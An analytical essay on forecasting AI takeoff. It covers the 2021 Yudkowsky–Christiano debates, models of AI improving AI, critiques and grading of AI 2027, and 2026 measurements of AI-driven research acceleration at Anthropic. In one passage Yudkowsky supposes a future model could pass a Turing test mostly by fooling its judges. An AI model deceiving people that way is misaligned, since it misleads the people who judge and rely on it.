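In his 2013 paper "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", Yudkowsky tried to connect his model to data. The paper is about how much additional intelligence a mind gains when it invests its intelligence in improving itself. In the September 2021 log with Christiano, Yudkowsky described his method as taking a historical observation and working out what limit it sets on the curve relating investment to return.

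Yudkowsky drew most often on human evolution. Natural selection works by adding genes, and few genes separate people from chimpanzees. The ancestors of both were selected for abilities such as finding food and outwitting rivals, yet people can also do nuclear physics, which nothing in their past selected for. Yudkowsky concluded that a modest change to a chimpanzee-like design can produce a huge range of abilities at once, and that AI developers might stumble on such a change too. Christiano had argued that engineers would find the useful intermediate stages because they are trying to make useful systems, whereas evolution did not select animals for usefulness. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows what designs are possible, whatever evolution selected for.

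Cotra looked in the paper for a calculation of how quickly humans should have evolved if brain size were the main cause, but found only qualitative statements. She asked about this on 21 September, and Yudkowsky sketched the argument he would make. Elephants have brains three to four times as heavy as ours. If adding more brain reliably made animals more intelligent, large animals should have evolved high intelligence that way first, since the extra energy would have been a relatively small burden for them. Neither elephants nor large dinosaurs did. So our ancestors must have had something the others lacked, presumably better ways of using their neurons.

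This is a good example of the method and of where it is vulnerable. The conclusion follows only if greater intelligence would have helped a dinosaur about as much as it helped an ape, which Cotra doubted. Christiano pointed to birds, which are very intelligent for the size of their brains and the energy they use. Mammals could evidently have had such brains but did not, so evolution does not produce every possible improvement. He also noted that brain size had been growing unusually fast in both primates and birds long before chimpanzees and humans split. Yudkowsky thought his own theory predicted exactly this. Neither had shown that the facts were more likely under his theory than under the other's.

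Ngo was once persuaded by the argument that AI would advance rapidly because humans had done so by evolutionary standards. After studying the details, he found it less convincing, because he came to think that the sudden growth of human culture had caused much of the human advance and that nothing similar would happen when developers train AI. Yudkowsky answered that AI would have other advantages, such as being able to add more hardware. When a model has this many parts, new details can shift the forecast in either direction.

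### The claims of 2021, and the restatement of 2025

Yudkowsky told Christiano in 2021 that he was confident about the late phase. He did not think he knew much about the years before it, and said it was "daring enough" to claim any knowledge of the future. He thought he could in principle have known enough about Go in 2014 to predict that computers would master it within two years, but he had not. He said such predictions are hard because nobody can easily tell how much thinking a task requires until a machine does it.

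Yudkowsky regarded trends as surface effects of deeper causes. He argued that someone judging the world by visible results 5 million years ago would have dismissed the idea that brains could outpace evolution. Even 20,000 years ago, that observer would have seen creatures with hand axes who could eat only as much as their surroundings offered. Christiano thought a good observer would have done better. By 20,000 years ago, brains had been growing quickly for millions of years and culture had been speeding up for tens of thousands, so someone extending the acceleration would have expected enormous changes within tens of thousands of years. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone without hindsight would have picked that trend.

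A mechanism model can also be accurate about its subject but mislead because something outside it happens first. On 14 September, Yudkowsky gave an example from his own forecasting. In 2008 he had argued that AI would gain great power by improving itself, but he did not foresee that developers could get a long way just by giving ordinary learning methods vastly more computing power. He said his arguments about self-improvement had not been false, but that other things "were also true" and had happened first. Ngo answered that such a forecast always assumes nothing else will make the model irrelevant, and that when this assumption fails, the argument as a whole was wrong. Yudkowsky accepted that and said he had learned to state such assumptions aloud.

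Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, an answer on the book's website, they accept that a line which has been straight for years will often stay straight for another year or two. But they object that people usually want to know what will happen in the world when the line reaches a given height. Their example is perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next word. It falls smoothly as models grow, but nobody could have calculated from it how well a model would play chess. People had to run the model to find out. Similarly, they write, nobody knows what height on any graph marks the ability to kill everyone.

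For this reason the book doesn't predict dates, which the authors consider hard, and addresses only a few questions they consider easy. The objection to dates is sound, and Moravec's forecast had already illustrated it. But it also limits what the authors can infer from a graph. If nobody knows what a given height means, they can't use the graph to show that a dangerous threshold is near or that AI will cross it abruptly, so they need the mechanism model to support those claims.

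### The nuclear pile

Nuclear physicists in the 1940s did know which height mattered. In a pile of uranium and graphite, a neutron can split a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons. Some of these split further atoms, while others escape or disappear into the surrounding material. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. Uranium also gives off a few neutrons spontaneously. If k is below 1, each of these source neutrons starts a chain that dies out, and the total number of neutrons in the chain is

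1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

That comes to 10 neutrons when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. At k = 1 the sum has no limit, and above 1 each generation is larger than the last, so the reaction grows until something stops it.

Yudkowsky used the example of a nuclear pile to answer Christiano's claim that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. He agreed with the claim but said the gap might be only a month or an hour. He pointed out that piles with neutron multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 are almost identical but behave completely differently. The mathematics supports him, because a small, smooth change in the cause can produce an abrupt change in the effect wherever output feeds back into its own growth.

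The same mathematics can give warning, however. Suppose that each new layer of a pile raises k by 0.02:

| Layers added | k | Neutrons per source neutron | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 12.5 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 16.7 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 25 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.02 |

The neutron count creeps upwards, so what is coming is easy to miss from the count alone. A forecaster who knows the formula can plot the inverse of the count, which equals 1 − k. It falls in a straight line and will reach zero at the fifth layer.

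Enrico Fermi's team forecast from a model of the mechanism when they built the first critical pile at the University of Chicago in November 1942. As they added layers, they measured the neutrons and plotted an inverse of the count, corrected for the pile's growing size. By extending the line, they predicted that the pile could become critical at about the 56th layer. On the night of 1 December they completed the 57th and stopped, with strips of neutron-absorbing cadmium still in place. The next day a colleague drew out the last cadmium rod in steps. At each step Fermi calculated on a slide rule where the count would level off, and it leveled off there. Then he predicted that the count would keep climbing after the next step, and it did.

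The warning had begun much earlier. Fermi had been measuring small test piles since 1941 to estimate k for an unlimited pile of the same material. His first estimate was 0.87. By the summer of 1942, with purer materials, it was just above 1, and the physicists knew that a large enough pile would sustain a chain reaction.

Yudkowsky was right that an almost-critical pile existed only shortly before the critical one, since each layer took only hours. But the people with the right mechanism model also predicted the path in detail, because they knew which quantity mattered and how to measure it. Yudkowsky's answer is that nobody has found the equivalent of k for intelligence. When Christiano asked on 14 September whether one could measure the rate of AI progress, Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis of such a graph would be. The lack of such a measure explains why he can't predict AI's path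 the way Fermi predicted the pile's. It also means that the pile is an example of a feedback threshold but not evidence that AI has one.

The pile also shows that whether a reaction grows, how fast it grows and how soon it has major consequences are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. The reaction grows when k is above 1, but its speed also depends on how quickly the neutrons emerge. Fermi's pile reached a k of about 1.0006, and its output doubled roughly every two minutes. It would have doubled about every second if a small fraction of the neutrons had not emerged several seconds late. The pile produced half a watt on its first day, and the United States needed another two and a half years and a huge industrial programme to make a bomb.

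Ngo and Yudkowsky later discussed whether AI's effects would have thresholds. Yudkowsky argued that complicated systems usually have thresholds, and that people imagine one smooth curve only because they don't yet know the details. Ngo replied that people will do whatever AI can't, so a missing ability would slow progress without stopping it. He thought culture had made such a sharp difference for early humans because they had no cleverer species to fill their gaps. Yudkowsky agreed that people would fill AI's gaps, but expected this to lead to only marginally new products and little economic growth. Ngo's argument weakens the comparison with a nuclear pile, where nothing makes up for missing neutrons.

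### When a mechanism beat a trend

The Phillips curve is the historical case that Yudkowsky could not think of in 2008. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips found in almost a century of British data that wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for American prices, and many economists came to believe that a government could lower unemployment by accepting a little more inflation. The 1960s seemed to confirm this. Between 1961 and 1969 American unemployment fell from 6.7% to 3.5%, while inflation rose from 1% to 5.5%.

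In the late 1960s Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman independently argued that the menu would not last. Low unemployment goes with inflation that is higher than people expected, they reasoned, and people learn. In a simple version of their model,

inflation = expected inflation + 0.5 × (6% − unemployment)

If people expect 2% inflation and the government holds unemployment at 4%, inflation is 3%. People then expect 3%, so inflation rises to 4% the next year and 5% the year after, whereas the old curve implies it would stay at 3%. The government has to accept ever-rising inflation or let unemployment return to 6%. If it chooses the latter, the country has 6% unemployment with higher inflation than before, a combination that isn't on the old curve.

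In 1975 American unemployment was 8.5% and inflation was 9.1%, although earlier data had linked high unemployment to low inflation. The following year Robert Lucas stated a general rule, now called the Lucas critique. Patterns in economic data reflect how people behave under existing policies, so a government can't rely on them to predict the effects of a new policy that changes that behaviour. Yudkowsky gives a very similar warning about extending Moore's law past the arrival of faster minds.

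The oil price roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, which raised both inflation and unemployment for reasons outside the model, so Friedman and Phelps look somewhat more accurate than they were. Their forecast is still the best precedent for trusting a mechanism over a trend, but it had features that Yudkowsky's lacks. They named the curve that would fail, the policy that would break it and the direction it would move. Friedman also estimated that the first effects of unexpected inflation would take about two to five years to wear off, and that full adjustment would take a couple of decades. Anyone could check the forecast within ten years, and it differed from what those who trusted the curve expected.

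### Ngo's request for advance predictions

Ngo asked Yudkowsky for something similar on 14 September. Yudkowsky's fears about AI draw on expected utility theory, in which an agent multiplies how much it wants each possible outcome of an action by how likely that outcome is, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. Ngo asked what successful predictions anyone had made with the theory. He thought that a deep theory should explain things in unexpected areas, and that it would be strange for one to support strong claims about machines nobody can test yet while yielding nothing new about things people can test now.

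Yudkowsky said that this seldom happens, because people have usually reached the same conclusion already by common sense. Evolutionary psychology, for example, predicts that people will enjoy sex. No other theory of the mind specifically predicts this, and creatures might just as well have evolved to love rolling down hills, but a sceptic will reply that everybody knew it already. Expected utility likewise predicts that people want some things more than others and that, if a regulation stops them making money one way, they will look for another. He said his forecasts about AI were claims of the same kind and needed nothing more exotic.

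Ngo accepted that fitting known facts is evidence for a theory, but he worried that people easily overrate it. Many clever people have fallen for a theory because it explained the existing data so well, and the only reliable protection he knew of was to make predictions that could fail. Yudkowsky answered that the kind of process he was discussing has only two known examples, natural selection and human beings, and everyone has already seen what they did. He said a forecaster can either reason carefully about those two or profess humility while quietly relying on some other untested theory. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who has worked out roughly which way is north and should start walking, though with less confidence than someone who has a map.

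He also said that he did adjust his confidence, and that if AI were a matter of thermodynamics, he would dismiss a hopeful plan as a perpetual motion machine and end the discussion there. But that confidence is justified in thermodynamics because the theory has passed the sort of test Ngo wanted. It implies, for example, that no engine working between steam at 100°C and surroundings at 20°C can turn more than about 21% of the heat into work, and engineers can already check this on any engine they build.

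Expected utility theory may be able to make advance predictions. A commenter on the log offered some about bacteria, without having seen any results. Bacteria can often convert one nutrient into another and back again, and if evolution has made them efficient, they should not waste energy running both conversions at once. The commenter thought that less obvious predictions followed too. If the predictions proved correct, they would be evidence that the theory describes evolved organisms well, but they would provide little evidence about how suddenly AI will become powerful.

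Yudkowsky reasonably asked in return whether Ngo had demanded detailed predictions from Christiano's essay, which spends much of its length explaining why its theory need not fit what happened in human evolution. He suspected that people demand such predictions only when they already doubt a view. Christiano's offers to bet showed that he, at least, was ready to make them.

In the later conversation, Ngo asked again, more narrowly, whether Yudkowsky had predicted between 2008 and 2015 any of the abilities that AI would have before it reached human level. Yudkowsky said that none came to mind, and that his model did not require him to know such things, "unless there is a rare flash of predictability".

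## How to get checkable milestones from a mechanism model

Yudkowsky's model of intelligence predicted an endpoint but almost nothing about the years before it. Other people started from the same idea, that AI will help to improve AI, and built models that predict a path. To do this, they had to write down equations and choose numbers, often with little evidence.

A commenter on the September 2021 log made an early attempt to get checkable milestones from a mechanism model. They were frustrated that Christiano seemed to argue for continuous change and Yudkowsky for abrupt change, as if only one were possible. A continuous cause can produce an abrupt change in behaviour, as it does in a nuclear pile or a pan of water on a steady flame.

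### A model with two sources of growth

The commenter's model treats the quality of AI as a single number, q. People improve AI at a rate h, and AI improves itself at a rate proportional to how good it already is:

growth of q per year = h + r × q

Here r is the strength of self-improvement. If h is 1, r is 0.1 per year and q starts at zero, then after t years

q = 10 × (e^(0.1t) − 1)

| Years | q | People alone | Share of current growth due to AI |
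|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 26% |
| 7 | 10.1 | 7 | 50% |
| 20 | 64 | 20 | 86% |

Every quantity in the model changes smoothly. After one year q is only 5% above the straight line that people alone would have produced. After about seven years AI supplies half the growth, and after 20 years q is more than three times as high as the line.

In the early years q exceeds the line by a fraction of roughly r × t/2, so measurements accurate to 10% can't detect the gap until about year two. In practice it takes longer, because nobody knows h beforehand and a slightly steeper straight line fits the first two years to within about 5%. By year seven the bend is hard to miss, because a straight line that matches q at the start and at year seven is 21% too high at the halfway point.

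Even perfect measurements of q would not show where the growth came from. Suppose AI contributes nothing, but human effort starts at 1 and grows continuously at 10% a year. Then q follows exactly the same curve. To tell self-improvement from growing human effort, a forecaster has to measure the inputs too, or test how much progress AI makes without people. Christiano suggested such a test during the debate.

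Early data don't help if r is zero until some missing piece arrives. Another commenter compared Yudkowsky's view to a steam locomotive that lacks a vital part. People can push it at perhaps 1 km/h, and once someone fits the part it accelerates to 100 km/h, so it never travels at a steady 20. Someone else objected that the first real steam engines were feeble pumps, and that it took a long time to build one that could move its own weight. A defender of Yudkowsky's view replied that the first version of a technology can have an enormous effect, as the first atomic bombs did, even though later versions may be far better.

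Christiano told the first commenter that this was the right kind of model to discuss, and that he should have set one out himself. But he thought the formula was implausible. In his own models people's improvements compound, so human effort alone already produces exponential growth, and growth after the handover to AI is faster than exponential, as in his crossover argument. A simple formula with this behaviour is

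growth of q per year = (h + r × q) × q

The percentage growth rate now rises with q, and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. No real quantity can do that, so the formula must fail before then, but it can't be used to predict when. Christiano had also wanted Yudkowsky to provide a quantitative model of how AI would go quickly from much slower than people to much faster, but said he hadn't had much luck getting one.

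### Models that commit to a path

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, published a much larger model of this feedback. His report, which measured takeoff from 20% of tasks to all of them, split this gap into a distance and a speed. The distance was the increase in effective computing (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) needed to cross the gap. His best guess was a factor of 10,000, a judgement based on little data. The speed depended on spending, chips and algorithms, and it rose as AI took over more of the research. His median for the whole takeoff was about three years, which would require effective computing to grow about 20-fold a year. Because AI takes over tasks gradually in this model, it implies visible effects along the way.

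AI 2027, released in April 2025, is much more detailed. It is a month-by-month scenario in which AI fully automates coding in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had published a year-by-year forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who missed the date could have taken that forecast for a somewhat garbled history of the next four years. Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, where he and his colleagues wrote AI 2027. None of them considered 2027 the median date, but they thought it plausible.

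One of their supporting models extended METR's time horizons. It started with 15-minute tasks, which AI could complete 80% of the time, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The target was a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought this would require a horizon of ten years, while another thought it would require six weeks. Each gave about 40% probability to steady doubling and 40% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The model then added a speed-up for AI's help with research.

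*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist, pointed out what the shrinking doublings do to the forecast. However many there are, they take less than

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 45 months

The table shows how long each curve takes to reach ten working years, or 20,000 hours, before any speed-up from AI research:

| Starting horizon | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
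|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

On the second curve, starting with a time horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the superhuman coder by only eight months. The forecast date therefore depends much more on the choice of curve than on what AI can do at the start. The data available at the time couldn't justify that choice. METR had 11 data points, and the critic found two curves that fit them equally well, each with three adjustable parameters. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other reached a horizon of a few months.

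The forecasters preferred a second model, which began by estimating when AI would match the best human experts on a benchmark of research engineering. The critic found that its code used dates the forecasters had picked themselves, which differed from those given by the curve they had fitted to the benchmark. Lifland said the fit had informed the dates, and agreed to correct several points in the write-up. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* replied that the critic sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. That is a fair answer to some of the smaller complaints, but it doesn't answer the objection to the curve's shape, because the critic's two curves matched the past equally well.

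In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's first predictions in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, or 75% if every prediction counts equally.

| Quantity | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
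| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Most of the descriptive predictions were on pace, although the graders admitted that some had been easy. AI's contribution to software research was behind pace, mainly because the graders had lowered their estimate of its level in early 2025.

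The grade for time horizons depended on which curve counted as the forecast. Progress was at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times the pace of the erroneous curve that the team had originally displayed on its website. The critic had noticed in 2025 that no version of the model produced the displayed curve. A milestone is a poor test if forecasters can discover afterwards that they meant a different number, even when, as here, the mistake was honest and lowered their grade.

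By then the AI Futures Project had a new model, released on 31 December 2025. It also relies heavily on time horizons. It accounts for slower growth in computing power and research staff, but not for AI's help in designing better chips. Slowing the old scenario to 65% of its pace would put the takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Using the new model to account for the slower growth moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

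The two models also differ on the path to the same endpoint. To progress at the scenario's speed, AI had to reach an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026 under the old model, and about a year under the new one, roughly 17 times as long. So if AI misses such a milestone, the error may be in the formula that links time horizons to automation rather than in the idea that AI speeds up its own development. A model that specifies a path gives critics more to check, but much of what they check is added assumptions like this formula.

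### Working backwards from an endpoint

If a forecaster names an endpoint and a date but no path, someone else can work out what would have to happen first. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Ryan Greenblatt derived milestones from this forecast in late 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

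Greenblatt first made the endpoint precise. Powerful AI would have to be able to automate AI research almost completely, and Anthropic's forecast would be clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do this by the start of July 2027. He assumed that Anthropic expected fairly smooth progress, since a forecast of a sudden breakthrough would imply no milestones. He then took the path to powerful AI from the AI 2027 scenario. He estimated that AI in October 2025 matched the scenario's AI 27 months before it became powerful AI. Only 17 months remained until March 2027, so he shortened the path to about 60% of its original length.

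| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Tasks AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | about 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | one day |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5 times | many months |
| December 2026 | full automation | – |
| February 2027 | full automation of all AI research | – |

Greenblatt himself expected AI progress in December 2026 to be roughly where this table puts it in March 2026, and he gave powerful AI by early 2027 a 6% chance. He also wrote down how new evidence would change his forecast. If engineers were working three times as fast by June and AI was usually completing multi-week tasks, he would raise the 6% to about 15%. If progress fell between his forecast and the table, he would expect powerful AI sooner than he had before, and he thought Anthropic should expect it later. These rules meant that people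 could use the 2026 figures as evidence for or against each view long before July 2027.

AI can now do tasks only a small fraction as long as those in the table. Greenblatt suggested halving METR's time horizons to estimate the length of a company's own engineering tasks that AI can do. METR's latest figure for public models is up to 27 hours, which gives up to 13.5 hours, or nearly two working days. That is somewhat better than Greenblatt expected, but the table's three months of work is about 500 hours. If task lengths double every 3.6 months, AI would need another 19 months to get there. Unreleased models are probably ahead of public ones, but they would need an enormous lead to close this gap.

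The speed-ups are harder to check because they happen inside the company. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code as before. Thomas Kwa of METR estimated the effect on research in a note that some of his METR colleagues disagreed with. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and code and other work can partly substitute for each other, eight times the code makes them about 2.8 (√8) times as productive. That would match the June milestone almost exactly. But if the other half of the job is a strict bottleneck, they can be at most twice as productive, however much code AI writes.

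### Measuring the feedback at Anthropic

All these models depend on how much AI speeds up AI development. METR tried to measure this in its November estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. The team tracked a combined score from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of earlier progress in one.

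METR also looked at the inputs, which the two-term model shows to be essential. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, half of current progress comes from the acceleration, and 80% of that half means AI accounts for about 40% of current progress. In the two-term model, AI reaches that share after about five years, when the curve has clearly begun to bend.

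The estimate is much less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Outsiders can't easily fill the gap because, as Mowshowitz points out, data from the public models alone would also fit a single jump with the same pace before and after it. The acceleration is clear only with the internal models included.

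In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much more work researchers would have to do to double the pace of AI progress. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra rounded this to 2 to 3 times because AI may not be responsible for all of the speedup. Better algorithms in turn come from researchers' work and from experiments, which need computing power of their own. In a simple model where the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of the researchers' work, so they need to do 4 to 9 times as much. The easiest improvements also run out sooner at the faster pace, so she raised the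 estimate to roughly 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times, close to Cotra's result, but such reports deserve caution. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered it very unlikely that Mythos, an earlier Anthropic model, helped even as much as having every employee do everything four times as fast. Cotra's calculation doesn't use the staff's reports, but METR's uncertainty carries over to it. An acceleration of 1.4 times would imply a much smaller gain.

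If the speed-up is anywhere near tenfold, Anthropic has passed Greenblatt's September milestone of a fivefold speed-up, even though task lengths are far behind. He had expected the two to rise together. His rule of halving METR's figures may no longer hold, particularly if Anthropic trains its models on its own code, or the speed-up may be smaller than it looks. The December milestone of full automation still looks out of reach. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and nears full automation at the end of the year, about 12 months late. But Greenblatt's own forecast was too slow, since he had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. This looks like the intermediate case, for which he had promised to shorten his timelines and advised Anthropic to lengthen its own.

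The measurement also changes the grade for AI 2027. It predicted that AI would be speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026, and in February the graders judged this prediction to be behind schedule. Cotra's range of 2 to 3 would put it on schedule or ahead.

A single estimate of the acceleration can't show which growth curve AI is on. Cotra points out that as improvements become harder to find, AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at twice the old pace. If a later assessment again found a doubling, that would suggest AI's growing help was roughly offsetting the growing difficulty. If it found three or four times the old pace, with no matching rise in computing power or staff, that would favour the faster-than-exponential curve that Christiano expected after the handover.

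## How to find a question on which two forecasters disagree

In September 2021, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Cotra spent hours looking for an event that could test the two views. It had to be one that someone could later check, and to which Christiano and Yudkowsky gave different probabilities. They went through more than ten proposals and did not agree on terms for any of them.

### Bets that only one side could collect

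On 14 September, Christiano proposed a bet on whether world output, which normally grew by 3 or 4% a year, would grow by 10% in some year before AI ended the world. Christiano thought this very likely. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard unless someone used a language model to persuade the public to support looser housing laws. They disagreed about a figure that economists publish, but while Christiano could win as soon as they reported such growth, Yudkowsky could not win until the world ended.

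Yudkowsky also noticed that output might grow by 10% simply because it was recovering from a pandemic. He and Christiano could have fixed that by measuring growth from the last normal year. It was harder to ensure that Yudkowsky could collect his winnings before the end of the world he predicted. A deadline of 2030, for example, could have allowed that, but Christiano had predicted the order of events, not their dates, so he might have lost merely because AI arrived late.

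Another solution is to pay the pessimist first. In a 2017 bet, the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. But this works like a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. A person might accept it just to borrow money, so the terms are weak evidence of how likely either man thought it was that AI would end the world by then.

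On 21 September Yudkowsky looked for an earlier point of disagreement by asking Christiano for the least impressive thing that could not happen before world output had doubled in four years. Christiano suggested automated factories that build more automated factories within a year, but Yudkowsky didn't expect those before the end either. Yudkowsky said that if Tesla were visibly preparing to build a factory that could copy itself, including its mines and chips, events would clearly be matching Christiano's view. But he pointed out that this test could prove only Christiano right. Christiano also doubted that anyone would automate mining early, since raw materials are cheap. A car factory that had no workers but bought in its metal and chips would have surprised neither man.

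The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, failed for a similar reason. Christiano said that AI would not pass a competent version, with a clever, practised judge, before the four-year doubling, and Yudkowsky said that it would not pass before the end of the world. Neither expected a pass in time to learn from it. Christiano also suggested an easier version, an hour's conversation with a judge who only wanted to know whether the other party was clever. Yudkowsky thought a successor such as GPT-6 might pass that, mostly by fooling people, so a pass would not have counted against him.

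Christiano and Yudkowsky made more progress when they discussed spending on AI. By then they were hiding their estimates from each other, because Christiano had earlier mentioned a figure for falling factory costs before Yudkowsky had made his own estimate, and Yudkowsky could not put it out of his mind. Cotra read the hidden messages and told them when they could look. Christiano had imagined Google investing $100 billion to train one model, with the whole industry spending far more. Yudkowsky had written that he would start to be surprised if AI cost more than a leading chip factory, and guessed that Christiano's figure was something like $10 trillion. He said that a single project costing more than $50 billion would slightly favour Christiano's view, and that one costing $10 trillion would favour it by perhaps 20 to 1.

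That was a likelihood ratio stated in advance, which is what they were looking for, but the terms still needed refining. Christiano then gave a figure of about $10 trillion, but it covered the whole effort, including data centres and chip manufacturing, while Yudkowsky was talking about one project. Christiano had also already read Yudkowsky's guess. And they set no date, so low spending could never count in Yudkowsky's favour, even though Christiano said that a lower figure made a fast takeoff more likely.

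### Starting from the same trend

Revenue from Codex was easy to measure but a poor guide to sudden changes in ability. When Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed it, Christiano forecast steady doubling, while Yudkowsky had no forecast and thought he might be talked into betting on "literally anything else but that". Christiano wanted to bet on whether revenue would end up above or below some line, because a big jump would surprise him but a failure would not. They could not decide how to measure jumpiness. Christiano said that programmers might adopt even a brilliant tool slowly, and that the size of each step would depend on when companies chose to release new versions. Yudkowsky worried that competition could keep the makers' income far below the tool's value to users.

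Cotra suggested MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. Christiano would have plotted scores against model size and estimated how much larger the next models would be. Yudkowsky didn't want to bet until he knew that this differed from his own default, which was also to extend the trend. He expected benchmark scores in particular to stay on trend, because developers work to raise them, but to become less meaningful. For example, he would not have been very surprised if GPT-4 had scored as predicted but seemed hardly cleverer than GPT-3 in conversation. Carl Shulman replied that people's impressions of language models had matched the benchmarks closely and would continue to. It seems they could have tested this disagreement by asking people to rate conversations, but neither gave a probability.

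Yudkowsky made one general prediction, that the time AI takes to go from barely managing a narrow task to beating every human at it would keep shrinking, as it had between chess and Go. Christiano was keen and asked for numbers. He proposed measuring how long AI took to get from the level of a $50,000-a-year engineer to that of a $500,000 one. He expected such transitions to take years, whereas chess and Go had taken decades. But Yudkowsky expected that someone would collect the past data and find that the times were shrinking, and that Christiano would then extend that trend too. They would end up making the same forecast, and Yudkowsky would feel that Christiano had borrowed his.

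The underlying dispute was over who should make a bold prediction. Yudkowsky thought that Christiano believed in an unusually orderly world and should therefore be able to make narrower predictions than other people. Christiano thought that he was describing the ordinary world, and that whoever called it surprising should say where the surprises would come. Each considered his own view the normal one, so neither felt he had a striking prediction to offer. Christiano was willing to put numbers on any quantity Yudkowsky chose, but Yudkowsky responded to the idea of betting on numbers by saying, "I don't think I know numbers."

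They considered using forecasts from superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-range probability forecasts, as a baseline. Yudkowsky was inclined to agree with superforecasters about the near future, while Christiano expected to beat them on most questions about machine learning. Cotra saw a possible bet in that difference, and Shulman suggested using the questions in an AI tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Yudkowsky and Christiano could have taken opposite sides of such a bet, but it would mostly have tested whether Christiano knew more about machine learning than the superforecasters. Christiano admitted that bets on numbers could end up measuring knowledge of numbers. Yudkowsky thought he might also beat superforecasters on Codex if he could ask Shulman whom to consult.

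A forecaster can also disagree with a market price instead of another forecaster. Christiano predicted that shares in the chipmaker Nvidia would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. Yudkowsky had no view on this but thought readers should be impressed if Christiano was right. Investments did not distinguish the two theories, however, because Christiano had put much of his savings into AI companies, and Yudkowsky believed that Nate Soares, who shared Yudkowsky's outlook, had done the same.

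### Cotra's objection about timing

Cotra found it hard to believe that two people could disagree so much about how AI development would end and not at all about what would happen before then. Yudkowsky seemed to expect powerful AI sooner than Christiano did, so she thought they must disagree about something that would happen before 2030. She thought Yudkowsky's view was narrower than Christiano's on this point, though Yudkowsky presented it as the more open one. If he believed that AI lacked some crucial insight, she thought he should also be able to say what AI could not do without that insight.

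She suggested asking whether coding models would double or quadruple programmers' productivity before the end, whether good researchers would earn $20 million a year, and whether anyone would train a model with 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Yudkowsky answered that the luckiest researchers already earned $20 million a year, but that if ordinary good programmers did, it would favour Christiano's view. He thought a 10-trillion-parameter model would show little, since someone could cheaply train a useless one to get a headline.

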